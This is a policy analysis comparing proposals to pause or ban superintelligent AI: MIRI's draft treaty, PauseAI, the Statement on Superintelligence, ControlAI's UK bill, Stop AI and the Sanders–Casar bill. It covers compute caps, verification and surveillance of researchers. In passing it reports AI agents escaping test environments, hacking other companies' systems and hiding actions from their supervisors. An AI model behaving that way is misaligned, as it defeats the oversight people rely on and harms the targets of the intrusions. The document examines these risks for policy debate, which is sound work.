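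On the drafters' assumptions, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would reach the Strict Threshold in twelve days and could train the forbidden 70-billion-parameter model in about ten weeks. In a year it could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times Stop AI's figure for GPT-4, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than three years. The plan is therefore much better at preventing huge secret projects than at enforcing its own cap. Hidden chips are a realistic worry, since the drafters estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

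Members that suspected a site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country could face up to twenty of these inspections a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory, though doing so would look suspicious. The earlier treaty required only a majority of the fifteen-seat council.

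Members would then have to rely on their own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, whom the agreement would protect from retaliation and offer asylum. In the later paper *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) also considers these the best ways to find covert projects, and calls secret data centres the hardest problem. He suggests paying informants, as the US financial regulator does. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. He also notes that no country has yet requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for those in the draft agreement.

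### Better methods under a fixed cap

As Finke pointed out, a compute cap would not stop progress. The drafters cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year.

At that rate, after about twenty months developers could match the forbidden 70-billion-parameter model without exceeding the cap. After just under six years, they could match it with 10²² FLOP, which requires no permission. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of the rate ranging from three to sixty times a year. At the fastest rate, developers would reach these two points after about five months and nineteen months.

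The agency could keep lowering the cap, but then it would have to find and monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could make the limits obsolete with little warning.

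The drafters therefore want to restrict research, though they call this "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The agency would forbid some of this work and supervise the rest. Members could not fund, teach or publish the forbidden work. The earlier treaty would have restricted all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The later version restricts such research only if it could lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

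### Policing the researchers

The limit on chips would do little to stop this research. Scher reports that around half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Anyone could own twice that many without declaring them, so inspectors would have to monitor people as well as chips.

The drafters think this is feasible because frontier AI development depends on few people. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and say the number critical to frontier development is commonly believed to be in the hundreds. Governments could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in their organisations. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including software on researchers' work computers, sting operations and lie detectors, though he acknowledges that scientists have not shown lie detectors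 to be reliable. He guesses that criminalising the research would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its former level.

People doing illegal research would also struggle to test their methods at scale. Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster. Inspectors at a declared facility would reject any method not on the approved list, which should slow secret research considerably unless the researchers also had a secret data centre.

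The danger to free inquiry is serious. The drafters point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret by default, even if a private citizen produces it. But American courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided it. Knowledge of AI is also much more widespread than knowledge of nuclear weapons, and tens of millions of people may have at least the basics. Scher warns that governments could use some of his measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

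The drafters answer that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, since one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This assumes that somebody could control it, which they think is unlikely with current methods. Their case for the surveillance depends more on the risk of extinction, so a reader who considers that risk very small has much less reason to accept the surveillance.

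### Whether the plan would still be enough

In 2025 the drafters believed their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today". They warned that more capable AI or new methods could weaken it. They also assumed that existing models could do little to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on preventing new training and let people use those models freely.

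That assumption looks much weaker in December 2026, because AI systems already carry out research. Scher wrote in June that by the time any agreement took effect, AI would probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it. Interviews and employment checks would not detect an AI system doing research while running on hidden chips. Inspectors would have to examine what people asked existing models to do, and the drafters had few ideas for checking this reliably.

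Barnett explains why the decision to let people keep existing models would be hard to correct later. A model may need 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. If a model that can do dangerous research spreads before the agreement begins, a cap on new training will not remove it. The decision was therefore much safer in 2025 than it would be now.

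The drafters also acknowledge that governments do not want such an agreement yet. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still promoted the agreement in May, but in September Trump rejected international control of AI before the United Nations. The drafters expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger. Barnett adds that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

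Leaders might be convinced only after AI systems do something much more alarming than the escapes of 2026. Systems capable of that would probably also be better at doing research on a few hidden chips, so governments could be most willing to sign the agreement when it is hardest to enforce. Barnett wants governments to start tracking chips now, before they decide whether to stop, because he doubts anyone will recognise the last moment at which a halt is still possible.

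## PauseAI and the Statement on Superintelligence: a ban until conditions are met

MIRI's draft agreement is mostly about enforcement. PauseAI's proposal and the Statement on Superintelligence are much shorter and give more prominence to the conditions for ending a ban. Both would keep a ban in place until people know how to develop the prohibited AI safely and the public has a say in it. ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies legislators for the same cause, has drafted a law with no such conditions.

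### What PauseAI would pause

PauseAI asks governments to halt training runs for the strongest general-purpose models until developers know how to make them safe and the models can be kept under democratic control. It wants a treaty to create an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would approve large training runs and test each finished model before allowing its release. It would also hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research, presumably to judge whether the pause could end.

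The proposal has two thresholds. Developers would need the agency's permission to train any model above a certain size. PauseAI suggests one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Training a model of that size on about 1.7 trillion tokens takes 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring would start under the MIRI researchers' proposal. Nobody could train a general system above the second threshold (10¹² parameters, 10²⁵ FLOP or an expected score of 86% on the MMLU test) without a guarantee that it was safe. The proposal doesn't target specialised systems, such as those that look for cancer in medical images.

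The second threshold barely changed when PauseAI replaced its earlier comparison with GPT-4 with an MMLU score, because OpenAI had reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4. Regulators can now check a number, although they would have to predict it before training began. The new threshold also covers efficient models that the compute limit misses. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took less than half of 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but its developer reported a score of 90.8%.

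In December 2026 this threshold would stop a company from training even a new model much weaker than the one its customers already use. In that respect the proposal is stricter than the word "pause" implies. When PauseAI called in 2026 for a treaty to pause "the development of frontier AI systems", a listener could easily have thought it meant a freeze at the level AI had already reached.

People could keep using stronger models that already exist, unless the agency applied its release rules to them. Those rules forbid releasing any model with dangerous capabilities, which would presumably include the agents that broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026.

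PauseAI has also changed its mind about how to get a treaty. In 2024 it wanted every member of the United Nations to sign one, starting with an international summit. By 2025 it had concluded that the three AI safety summits had produced nothing binding. It now wanted a faster process that no single country could veto, but it also called the involvement of the United States and China crucial. These aims conflict, because a country whose involvement is crucial can block a treaty by staying away. MIRI's researchers accept this and would give both countries a formal veto.

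PauseAI also suggests a route that would not need a treaty. If Nvidia, TSMC or ASML stopped, the whole industry would have to stop, so campaigners could lobby those three companies and the governments with influence over them. This might be quicker, but whoever controlled the chip supply would then decide when to resume, whatever PauseAI's conditions were.

Like MIRI's researchers, PauseAI expects better methods and chips to weaken any limit on compute. It thinks people may one day be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. It therefore suggests limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on improving the chips themselves. The 2024 version compared the publishing limits to government bans on illegal pornography. By April 2026 PauseAI was citing biosecurity, where it says limits on publishing dangerous research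 have worked quite well.

### PauseAI's two conditions for resuming

The first condition is that developers know how to build such systems safely. PauseAI asks for a guarantee but doesn't describe what evidence would count as one. It would also have the agency approve each training run.

The second condition, democratic control, would apply even to a system that everyone agreed was safe, because PauseAI thinks a superintelligence would be too powerful for any one company or country to control. Under the April 2026 version, a large enough coalition of countries could veto the deployment of a safe superhuman system. They could also object to the instructions its operators meant to give it or the values they had instilled in it. Democratic control would therefore have to continue after the pause, with countries able to refuse each new deployment.

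How democratic the treaty would be depends on who signs it. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for it, argues that a body like the United Nations would give people a say through the world's democracies, which would negotiate with the other powers. She thinks even a treaty between the United States and China alone would represent more of humanity than the present race does. That is probably true, since a few companies now make most of the decisions. But about four-fifths of the world's people live in neither country, and China's government is not a democracy.

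### The Statement, clause by clause

The Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It is one sentence long, and small choices of wording affect what it would require.

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", so the ban would apply before anyone had a product to sell. It would not affect today's chatbots or most research. What else it covered would depend on how superintelligence was defined. The Future of Life Institute's introduction to the text describes systems that far outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's press release for the launch refers to "most cognitive tasks". A system that outperformed everyone at mathematics, programming and persuasion but was poor at some other kinds of thinking might count as superintelligence under the second definition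 but not the first.

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" two conditions hold, which makes them minimum requirements for lifting it. A government could accept that both had been met and still keep the ban without contradicting the statement.

The first condition is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The word "will" means scientists must be confident both that a safe method exists and that developers, who may be in a hurry, will use it properly. A consensus that superintelligence *can* be safe would require only the method. The word "controllably" also rules out a system that is reliably kind to people but that nobody can overrule.

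The second condition is "strong public buy-in". The Statement does not say which public it means, or whether a poll, an election or a legislative vote would show that buy-in. The institute released an American poll with the Statement, but an American majority could hardly represent everyone a superintelligence would affect.

### Who signed, and what they agree on

The statement had 71,390 signatures at the latest count, including 5,000 from a petition with the same text by the campaign group Ekō. It had 32,214 when Mowshowitz wrote about it shortly after the launch. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, signed, as did five Nobel laureates. Other signatories include Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; Steve Bannon, who once advised Donald Trump; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; the papal adviser Paolo Benanti;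 the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore; and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan.

Most heads of the companies trying to build superintelligence had not signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft were not among the signatories, according to Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition*. Elon Musk, who signed the 2023 pause letter, had not signed this statement either.

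The Statement's two conditions let both people who want a delay and people who want a permanent ban sign it, and the signatories' comments in the press release show that they want different things. Bengio describes what researchers must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence", so he envisages the ban being lifted eventually. The actor Stephen Fry says there is no need to pursue superintelligence, and that by definition people could neither understand nor control it. If he is right about the definition, the first condition can never be met. Moore calls building it immoral as well as dangerous, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it "completely unnecessary".

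### The complaint that it is too vague

The Statement does not say who would decide whether the conditions had been met, or who would enforce the ban until then. Dean Ball, its best-known critic, argues that any serious attempt to fill these gaps would produce something the signatories would dislike. He asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. If someone has to build it to find out, governments would need an approved institution to build it, and that institution would control the most powerful technology ever made. The Marketing AI Institute quotes him as saying this sounds like "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

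The Statement's defenders reply that nobody offered it as a finished policy. According to its introduction, it aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. With common knowledge, each person who agrees also knows that the others agree, and so feels less alone in saying it. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can first establish that they care about something and then work out specific plans. He also asked why even Ball's version of the policy would be worse than doing nothing. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, compared the Statement to early calls to ban child labour, which reformers made before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

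Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice, and Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement and records the exchange, concedes this. Another difference is that legislators who set the working age too low can raise it the following year, but they might have no chance to correct too narrow a definition of superintelligence if the signatories are right about the danger.

The defence explains well what a petition is for. It also explains why Nate Soares signed, although he would have written a different text and wants a much stricter halt. It is less useful to a legislator, because the 71,390 signatures show that many people want a ban but give very little detail about what kind.

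### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The two conditions reappeared in March 2026 in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a much longer document backed by 313 organisations and more than 900 named people. Conservatives, progressives, trade unions and faith groups launched it together, and its 34 principles cover subjects from child safety to monopolies, as reported in Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). One principle repeats the Statement's prohibition and both of its conditions, but scientists need only agree that developing superintelligence "can" be safe and controllable, where the Statement uses "will". This makes the first condition a little easier to meet. Suleyman signed this version.

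Other principles in the Declaration set no conditions for being lifted. Developers must not design AI systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist being shut down or control weapons of mass destruction. Powerful systems must have an off-switch, and human control is "non-negotiable". As written, these rules would still apply after scientists and the public had approved superintelligence, so they would allow only a superintelligence that stays under human control and does not improve itself.

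The rule on self-improvement would also affect AI companies much sooner than the ban on superintelligence, because AI systems already do part of the research that produces their successors. By September 2026 the Future of Life Institute was pressing for immediate limits on this practice (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use*).

### ControlAI's case for prohibition

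Andrea Miotti, the founder and head of ControlAI, argues for a ban on national security grounds in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), an essay for the magazine *Persuasion*. Miotti writes that the whole system of international security is based on the assumption that humans control the most dangerous weapons. Miotti argues that a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives, so a government that built one would gain a rival to its own army and police. The essay concludes that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building one.

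He sees no technical solution in sight, and says that one would not be enough. If a scientist discovered how to control a superintelligence, another company or country could still rush ahead with an uncontrolled one. Governments therefore have a reason to act even if they are optimistic about alignment research. The Statement's word "will" also covers this risk.

Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then lead an international agreement. Members would watch for large data centres by satellite and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter anyone outside the agreement. He thinks this may be possible for only a few years, because better algorithms and chips will shrink the equipment that inspectors have to find. In a further article, published in TIME in September, Miotti (2026), *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still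 Can*, urged governments to act now rather than wait for "another warning shot".

To show that such a treaty is possible, Miotti points out that people were also sceptical about limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, and that nobody has used one in war since 1945. But the comparison doesn't fully support his case, because several countries have built nuclear weapons since the non-proliferation treaty came into force, and the world has survived because their governments chose not to use them. By Miotti's account, the makers of a superintelligence would not have that choice, so a single failure of the treaty could be catastrophic.

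Miotti had earlier drawn a comparison with the ozone layer, which began to recover after countries agreed to stop using the chemicals that damaged it (*The AI Ban We Need*, 2025). PauseAI cites the agreement on those chemicals, CFCs, and the treaty ban on blinding laser weapons. Both are encouraging examples of international agreement, but neither is a pause. The CFC ban, for instance, was not set to end once someone found a safe way to use the chemicals in spray cans.

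### A British bill without an exit

ControlAI has also drafted a bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in the British Parliament on 8 September 2026, and that within days more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government refused, although *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was considering narrower measures on national security. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI as ‘toolkit’ developed*.

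ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition is easier to connect to the danger than a comparison with human thinking, but it may cover much less general systems. Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A model that could do this to British systems might qualify, even if it was worse than most people at many other things.

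Anyone who developed such a system deliberately or recklessly could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally have to order its models destroyed. The same penalties would apply to automating AI research if AI systems shaped the work's aims or methods without a person approving each important stage.

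The bill's ban would be permanent, since no clause would end it. Under the bill, neither good intentions nor following a voluntary safety code would be a defence to deliberate development. When deciding whether a developer had been reckless, a court could give credit for extra precautions meant to prevent a superintelligence from coming into existence, but not for precautions meant to make one safe. A laboratory that had solved the alignment problem would therefore still be committing a crime if it built a superintelligence.

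Some of the bill's supporters have a conditional ban in mind. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence first and then assemble a coalition of states. But in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he says he signed the Statement, and he repeats its two conditions for lifting the prohibition. The bill would enact the prohibition without those conditions.

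### Could anyone meet the conditions?

Ball objects that nobody can show a superintelligence to be safe before building it. If that were always true, the first condition would be impossible to meet. Browne gives the first nuclear test, in 1945, as a counterexample. Some of the scientists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but they calculated beforehand that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead.

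The physicists could do this because they had a good theory of nuclear reactions. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a neural network will do when it becomes far more capable, so a consensus would have to rest on experience with weaker systems. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about how useful that experience is. If he is right, the first condition can't be met until there is a new science, but if his critics are right, researchers could gradually collect the evidence they need.

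Whether the ban could ever end also depends on how much safety is required. PauseAI sets the strictest standard, a guarantee, which engineers do not offer even for bridges. Bengio wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even when somebody misuses them, and hardly any useful technology could meet that standard. Stuart Russell asks only for "adequate safety measures". Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other things. The ban could end under Russell's or Mowshowitz's standard, but probably not under Bengio's.

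The two demands also differ in how much they would let researchers learn in the meantime. The Statement would allow them to train and study new systems short of superintelligence. PauseAI would stop new training at about the level of GPT-4 unless the developer could already guarantee safety, so researchers would have to rely on existing models. Those models are far more capable than GPT-4, and studying them properly could take years. Eventually, though, researchers would need to test whether a new alignment method worked on a new and larger system, and PauseAI's rule would prohibit training that system until the developer could guarantee it was safe.

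Public consent looks difficult for a different reason. People usually come to accept a technology by using it, but here they would have to accept it beforehand, so the reader who asked whether fire or the mobile phone could have passed the Statement's tests had a point. Still, if most of the scientists who now warn about superintelligence said that the danger had passed, many people would probably believe them. Public consent would therefore most likely follow scientific consensus, and may be the easier condition to meet. Measuring either one is a separate problem.

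PauseAI openly accepts that its pause might never end. The Future of Life Institute's prohibition could also last forever, since a consensus may never form. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure diseases within a few years will see little practical difference between a conditional ban and a permanent one. The two would differ only if the evidence for safety became strong, because Bengio would then have a reason to support lifting the prohibition and Fry would not.

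## Permanent bans: Stop AI and the Sanders–Casar bill

Stop AI, a group that blockades AI companies' offices, wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently. Its organisers believe that no evidence of safety could ever be strong enough to justify lifting the ban. Sanders and Casar also propose a permanent ban, but only on superintelligence, and they would let companies keep developing less capable systems under a regulator. Most of the reasons they give would support a temporary ban just as well.

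### What Stop AI wants governments to do

Stop AI's proposal to governments defines AGI as AI that is more intelligent and more economically productive than any one human across all domains. This is closer to what the Future of Life Institute calls superintelligence than to the usual meaning of AGI. But the ban would also cover much less capable models. Governments would make companies shut down all work on general-purpose models, defined as any model at least as capable as GPT-4, and destroy the ones they have. Stop AI draws the line there because such a model can learn tasks that nobody programmed it to do. The group fears that one of those tasks could be AI research, which might quickly lead to superintelligence.

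Under Stop AI's proposal, governments would begin by destroying every neural network that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Stop AI expects better methods to make this limit obsolete, so it also proposes a cap of 10¹² FLOP for all neural networks, ten trillion times lower. An H100 chip can do that much arithmetic in about a thousandth of a second. A language model with 10,000 parameters would reach the cap after training on about 17 million tokens, and today's models have billions of parameters.

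The second cap may be a mistake. Stop AI compares it to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but its figure for Watson is a speed in operations per second, while a training cap limits the total number of operations. Stop AI says its cap would allow some new single-purpose tools, but nearly every neural network that doctors now use to read scans took far more than 10¹² operations to train. If the group meant to limit speed, many ordinary laptops would exceed the limit.

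Stop AI would phase out the systems above this cap slowly, to keep infrastructure from collapsing. But its organisers say a collapse would be better than extinction, so on balance they prefer to move fast. They say they do "not necessarily" want to ban all AI, "just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive."

That would still allow very small neural networks and programs that don't use neural networks, though some of these would face further rules. Stop AI would ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and destroy any that already exist. Members of a profession could vote to keep an AI tool out of their work to protect their jobs. The proposal would also ban AI for mass surveillance and censorship, and for decisions, such as those on insurance claims, where biased data does more harm than good. These rules have little to do with extinction, and many people might want some of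 them without wanting to ban AGI.

To enforce the ban, Stop AI wants the United States to disband companies that work only on general-purpose AI, track computer hardware as it tracks nuclear supplies, and create a new federal agency. The agency's staff would need expert knowledge of AI, no financial interest in it, and a belief that controlling an AGI will never be possible. Stop AI considers this belief the most important qualification, because it thinks anyone without it would fail to enforce the ban. The requirement would do more than the word "permanent" to make the ban hard to end. Congress could repeal the law if it learned that control was possible, but the officials best placed to notice would have been hired partly because they believed it wasn't.

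The proposal focuses on AGI and on the United States, where the leading companies are, although the organisers plan to help people in China and Russia resist their own governments later. By February 2026 Stop AI wanted a binding international ban on superintelligence as well as AGI, according to Morgan (2026), who interviewed its organisers for the magazine *UnHerd*.

Stop AI changed its message more than its demand. Under a leader elected in autumn 2025, and after an internal crisis that November, the group began to emphasize jobs, surveillance and autonomous weapons more. Wynd Kaufmyn, a member of its leadership council, told Morgan that "we don't want the message to be all doom". Some of these worries would remain even if AGI turned out to be safe.

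### Whether control is impossible

Stop AI's main argument is that nobody should build an AGI without proof that it will stay safe forever. Since no experiment can supply that proof, the group concludes that nobody should ever build one. The organisers give the same answer to people who hope AGI will cure cancer or solve climate change.

One objection is that no experiment can prove that anything will stay safe forever. People accept vaccines and governments without such proof, and a rule that required it would forbid nearly everything. Stop AI can answer that a bad vaccine wouldn't cause human extinction. The long time span also matters, because even a small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of catastrophe each year is *p*, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1%, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century and a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years.

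That calculation assumes that the risk never falls. In a hypothetical case where it began at 1% a year and halved every year as people learned to manage the system, the total risk would be only about 2%, however long the system ran. Stop AI's argument therefore has to assume that people would not keep getting better at controlling the system, or that the system would get better at escaping control just as fast.

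One argument for impossibility comes from computer science and doesn't rely on experiments. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict whether every other program will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect safety checker could tell whether running any given program would ever harm people. Take a program that only does arithmetic, and add an instruction to do something harmful as soon as the arithmetic ends. The new program is dangerous only if the original one stops. The checker could therefore solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable, so no such checker can exist.

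This proof is sound, but it only rules out a checker that works on *every* program. Developers need just one superintelligence that they can check, and mathematicians already prove that particular programs stop or work correctly. To justify "never", someone would have to show that no superintelligence of any design could pass, and nobody has. The practical difficulties are still severe, because nobody can read today's neural networks well enough to check them or express "harms people" in mathematical terms. Those are good reasons not to build a superintelligence with present methods, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares argue, but they don't show that every future method will fail.

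### Consent, work and the place of human thought

Stop AI also argues that the companies have no right to take this risk. In a second document, it accuses OpenAI of "knowingly risking everyone's lives". Kaufmyn wants people from every walk of life to demand that companies stop building harmful technologies "when we are telling them not to". A mountaineer may risk her own life, but a laboratory that might cause human extinction risks everyone's, without the agreement of most people alive or of future generations, who cannot give it.

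If everyone had to agree first, though, governments could hardly allow cars or power stations, which also put strangers at risk. A ban would also affect people who never agreed to it, such as a patient whose disease a superintelligence might have cured. Democracies usually let elected governments decide such questions, but a majority could then vote to allow superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence leaves that possibility open when it asks for strong public buy-in.

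Stop AI itself uses majority opinion to support its case. It cites 2023 polls in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence and 72% wanted AI development to slow down, and it concludes that most people already want development to stop. The polls don't show that, let alone that most people support destroying existing models. Relying on majority opinion would also make it awkward for Stop AI to ignore a later majority that wanted something different.

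A supporter of the permanent ban could argue that no majority has the authority to risk the lives of people who voted against taking that risk. This is a better defence, since many constitutions similarly protect basic rights from majority votes. It still depends on the risk being substantial. Governments already let majorities impose tiny risks of death on everyone, so the argument would weaken as evidence of safety improved.

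Stop AI's remaining argument would apply even if AI were safe. Its organisers believe that human thought should "always remain at the forefront of intelligence". They expect AGI to take most jobs, including ones that people enjoy, and to leave many people without a purpose. Even a superintelligence that did exactly what people asked would have this effect, because it would do their research, writing and planning better than they could. This is the group's strongest argument for a permanent ban, because progress in alignment would not resolve the objection.

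People keep doing things that machines do better. Computers have been able to beat the world's best chess player since 1997, and millions of people still play. This is only partly reassuring, because very few of them play for a living, and most workers need someone to want what they produce. The stronger reply is that people disagree about work. Someone with a dull or dangerous job might be delighted to lose it if their income were secure. A permanent ban would make that choice for them and for everyone born later, so the argument from consent counts against the ban.

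The physicist Anthony Aguirre's 2023 essay *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* makes a more moderate case against building superhuman AI. It argues that superhuman general-purpose AI would overturn basic parts of human society and would probably be uncontrollable. Aguirre wanted hard limits on the compute used to train and run neural networks, so that companies would concentrate on AI that people can understand and control. If he is right that this kind of AI could provide most of the benefits, a permanent limit would sacrifice much less than Stop AI's ban. He has proposed a training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a quadrillion times Stop AI's lower cap, so supporters of a permanent limit can disagree about whether to allow almost any AI system now in use.

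Aguirre's critics can reply that nobody knows how much weaker systems will achieve. Some diseases may be too hard for them to cure, and people could die of those diseases because of the limit. His reason is also a weaker argument for making the limit permanent than Stop AI's belief in human primacy. If researchers learned to understand and control a superhuman system, it would be the kind of AI he wants companies to build, although he could still object to its effects on society.

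### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and published its text on 23 September. Their main stated reason was that AI agents had left their test environments that summer and hacked into other companies' systems. They also worry that people could use AI to create new viruses as weapons. Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

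The sponsors say the bill would hold AI companies to their own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes Meta and OpenAI as saying in 2025 that they would stop development if they could no longer make their systems safe, and Anthropic as making a similar commitment in 2023. It accuses all three of doing nothing meaningful to honour these statements. But each company promised to stop only while its safeguards were inadequate, so the promises are a good argument for the bill's pause but not for its permanent ban.

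*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would begin immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules in place. Companies would then need a charter from the department to develop or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call, they would also have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

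This threshold is ten times the highest that MIRI's researchers would allow. During the pause, a developer could still train a model with about 110 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, since 6 × (1.1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) is just under 10²⁵. MIRI's researchers cite a threefold yearly improvement in methods. At that rate, a developer who stayed just below the threshold could, after two years, build a model as capable as one trained today with about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That wouldn't matter much if the pause lasted a few months, but a fixed limit would become quite weak over several years.

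PauseAI's pause ends when developers know how to make their systems safe, whereas this one ends when a government department is ready, so its length would depend on politics. A president who disliked the AI industry could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one who disliked the law could shorten it by filling them quickly and approving lenient rules. The department might insist on strong evidence of safety before granting a charter, and a board of experts would advise it, but the pause could end without any progress in alignment.

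The superintelligence ban would continue after the pause. Companies with charters could keep making their systems more capable until they reached superintelligence, whereas Stop AI would never let them get close to it. If someone built a superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise its destruction. People who broke or tried to evade the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government would dissolve them.

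The ban would apply in the United States whether or not other countries agreed to one. American officials would then seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls. Roll Call reports that Casar acknowledged objections, some from the technology industry, to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He argued that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it doesn't address what would happen if China continued development.

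### What the bill would count as superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary set the threshold at AI able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is low enough to cover AGI and perhaps products already on sale. It also covered weaker models that somebody could easily modify to reach that level.

The definition published on 23 September is narrower. Stan describes a system that "beats" human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, so a system that only equals people no longer qualifies, and "most" is harder to satisfy than "a broad range". This part of the law would allow an AGI that roughly matched human workers, although the pause and the charter system might still apply to it.

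Even the narrower definition leaves unclear whether a system has to outperform an average adult or the leading expert in each field. A model could beat most people at most written tasks and still lose to a good lawyer or biologist. Whether the ban covers a system also depends on which tasks a court counts, because a list of mostly physical or social tasks would exclude systems that a list of office work would include. Since violators could go to prison, developers would have a strong interest in challenging the wording, and American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people couldn't tell what it forbids.

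A second test covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The September summary had given "undermining the U.S. government" as an example, which might have applied to a program that was only very good at hacking or propaganda. The test resembles the definition in MIRI's draft agreement, and inspectors could not safely check whether a system meets either one. MIRI's researchers rely on their compute limits instead, but the Sanders–Casar bill uses a compute figure only to decide which systems to pause.

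Regulators would therefore need signs that a developer was getting close. The bill lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, include a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, or help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Casar says the bill would ban systems that show these characteristics, but Stan calls self-modification a warning sign to watch for, which would be a much milder rule. The sponsors' early material was similarly ambiguous. In their announcement, they listed systems that can evade shutdown among those the bill would ban, but in their summary they said the agency would supervise the removal of that ability.

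The two rules would have very different effects in practice. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. This criticism is strong if Casar's description is right. The sponsors justify the bill by citing agents that hid their actions from the people supervising them, and a ban on AI that can deceive humans would presumably cover those agents and many ordinary chatbots. If the department only had to monitor these traits and make sure developers removed the dangerous ones, existing systems could stay in use while they were being fixed. But developers can't yet reliably remove deception, so even the milder rule could keep some systems off the market for a long time.

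The definition also fits poorly with the sponsors' reasons for the ban. Sanders said he wanted to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control", but the first test measures only how capable a system is, so a superintelligence that people could fully control would still be illegal. Adding control to the definition would bring the law closer to its purpose, but any company could then argue that its own system was under control. The sponsors may reasonably prefer a ban that doesn't depend on winning that argument in court.

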